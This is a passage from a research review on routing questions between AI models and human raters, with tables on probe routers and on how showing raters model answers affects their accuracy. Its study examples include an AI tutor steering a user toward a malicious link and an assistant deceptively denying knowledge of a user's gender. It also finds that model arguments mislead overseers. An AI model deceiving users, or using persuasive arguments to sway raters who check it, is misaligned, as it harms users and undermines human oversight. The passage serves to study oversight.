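The probe beat both the raters and Qwen on two of the eight datasets, by 3.8 points on the reasoning puzzles and 0.8 on Liar's Bench. Both gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the accuracies. The probe chose the raters for 95.8% of all questions. Among the questions where it chose Qwen, there were 36 that only Qwen got right and 23 that only the raters got right. The net gain over always using the raters was 13 questions out of 3,147, while the oracle would have gained about 330.

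The results for the reasoning puzzles suggest that the probe mostly recognised types of question. It sent all 31 questions about what a pronoun refers to and 48 of 50 about cartoon captions to the raters, but it sent 34 of 54 puzzles about who is telling the truth to Qwen. Within each of the five types of puzzle, it did no better than always using the better source for that type. A developer could get about the same result by comparing the two sources on each type of question and using the better one for that type.

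Routing is easy when one source has much better information, as with the web-search questions. The raters were right about ten times as often as Qwen, and the probe sent them every question. Qwen's accuracy of 7.9% suggests that it had no search engine, unlike Sonnet and Gemini. If so, the raters' search results were a kind of private context. But the raters had this advantage across the whole dataset, so the dataset does not test whether a probe can pick out individual questions to send to raters.

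Predicting whether the raters will be right seems harder than predicting whether the model will be. On Xu and colleagues' items, a network that Shi and colleagues trained to predict whether people would be right had an AUROC of 0.61, while the similar network for Qwen's answers reached 0.73. A few hundred training questions may also be too few for a probe to learn finer distinctions.

Shi and colleagues also tried a router that needs no access to a model's internals. They gave GPT-5.4-mini the text of each question and written rules about who tends to do better, then asked it to choose between itself and the raters. The rules came from patterns in Xu and colleagues' data. For example, people had done better on simple questions that one search could answer, and on spotting an assistant that was socially manipulating someone.

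These patterns did not carry over. On average across the eight datasets, the router was 1.1 points less accurate than GPT-5.4-mini alone and 15 points below the oracle. Adding worked examples to the instructions made almost no difference to its accuracy. On Liar's Bench, the router beat the model by about 5 points but was 6 to 7 points worse than the raters. It was not significantly better than both the model and the raters on any dataset. It also applied its rules inconsistently. With the worked examples added, it changed its choice on 20 of the 54 truth-telling puzzles, classifying the same puzzle as a mechanical task under one set of instructions and as formal reasoning under the other.

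The earlier patterns came from a different model and partly different tasks, so this doesn't show they were false. But patterns found in past disagreements need a new test before anyone uses them as a rule.

### Routing with access to the answer

Routing can also happen after the model has answered. Shi and colleagues tested three such methods on Qwen: a linear probe of the activations at the end of its answer, the add-on that judges answers, and a version of the model fine-tuned to better estimate its own uncertainty. None consistently beat the better single source.

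The add-on was the most accurate of these on the household-robot tasks, at 85.5% compared with 84.7% for the raters and 76.9% for Qwen. But it sent 96% of those questions to the raters, so it differed little from always using their answers. Methods that relied more on Qwen's answers avoided some of the raters' errors but also missed more of their useful corrections.

With Sonnet and Gemini, the missed corrections were concentrated in the safety tasks. In the robot, deception and sabotage datasets, about 59% of the available human corrections were missed by both self-consistency and the router that used only the question text, compared with 3% to 4% in the other five datasets. Some of these misses were ties, in which a model gave the same wrong answer five times and all three raters disagreed with it. Both sides then had full confidence, and the rule kept the model's answer. With Sonnet, this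 blocked 39 correct refusals of unsafe robot instructions.

### Showing raters the model's answer

It may seem natural to show raters the model's answer before they decide. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance on sentences where the AI was unsure, using a separate group of raters for each. On the 280 sentences that the routing rule had sent to people, three of the conditions gave these accuracies:

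| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sentence | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% was calculated from the other figures in its row. Seeing the verdict and reasoning helped raters most when the AI was right but made them much worse when it was wrong. Search results and quotations also helped when the AI was right, and did no harm when it was wrong. Of the nine forms of assistance tested, only this one significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023), although one such result in nine could be due to chance. Showing the AI's arguments for both verdicts did not help, perhaps because raters had twice as much to read.

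In a follow-up with more raters per sentence, people who saw the search results and quotations reached a majority-vote accuracy of 84.5% on these sentences. Routing to them raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to the original raters. Some of the improvement probably came from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, routing to practised raters who worked without assistance reached an overall accuracy of 90.3%. The search results and quotations no longer helped in that round, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them significantly worse.

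Xu and colleagues showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, for questions on which the model had low confidence. The raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% when the model was right, but only from 19.3% to 24.6% when it was wrong, a rise that was not statistically significant. Raters adopted one of the suggestions 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

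A second method divided each question into smaller ones and asked people only about the ones the model was unsure about. It failed on all 17 deception items in the test. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided this item into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

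Shi and colleagues found a clear loss of useful corrections. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, with a short argument for each. In another, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows the accuracy of the raters' majority vote:

| Assistance | All items | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
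| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Divided task from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the raters did better on items the model got right. But the share of all items on which they could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune.

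In one of these conversations, an assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters recognised this as deceptive. Two of the three raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers said it was not deceptive. The candidates included the right answer, but also an argument that the assistant had told the truth.

Shi and colleagues did not record assigning raters to conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the loss. The assistants also had no search engine, while the comparison versions of Sonnet and Gemini had one on factual questions. This difference may help explain why the candidate answers lowered the raters' accuracy on web-search questions by 26 points. But Jain and colleagues found the same kind of harm with an assistant that could search. In both studies, showing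 raters the model's conclusions made the raters less useful on the cases where a router most needs them.

### Comparison with current models

All the models in these studies are much less capable than the best public models of December 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024 and GPT-5-mini from 2025. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview are more recent but were not the strongest models available when Shi and colleagues collected their ratings in July and August 2026. Qwen3.5-9B is a small open model.

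Stronger models will probably leave raters fewer errors to correct on these tasks. Shi and colleagues already rejected several tasks because a screening model did too well on them, including one on finding hidden backdoors in code, where it scored 95.8%. Harder tasks would leave raters more errors to correct, but Jain and colleagues expect reliable reference answers to become harder to obtain as models approach or exceed the ability of the experts who supply them.
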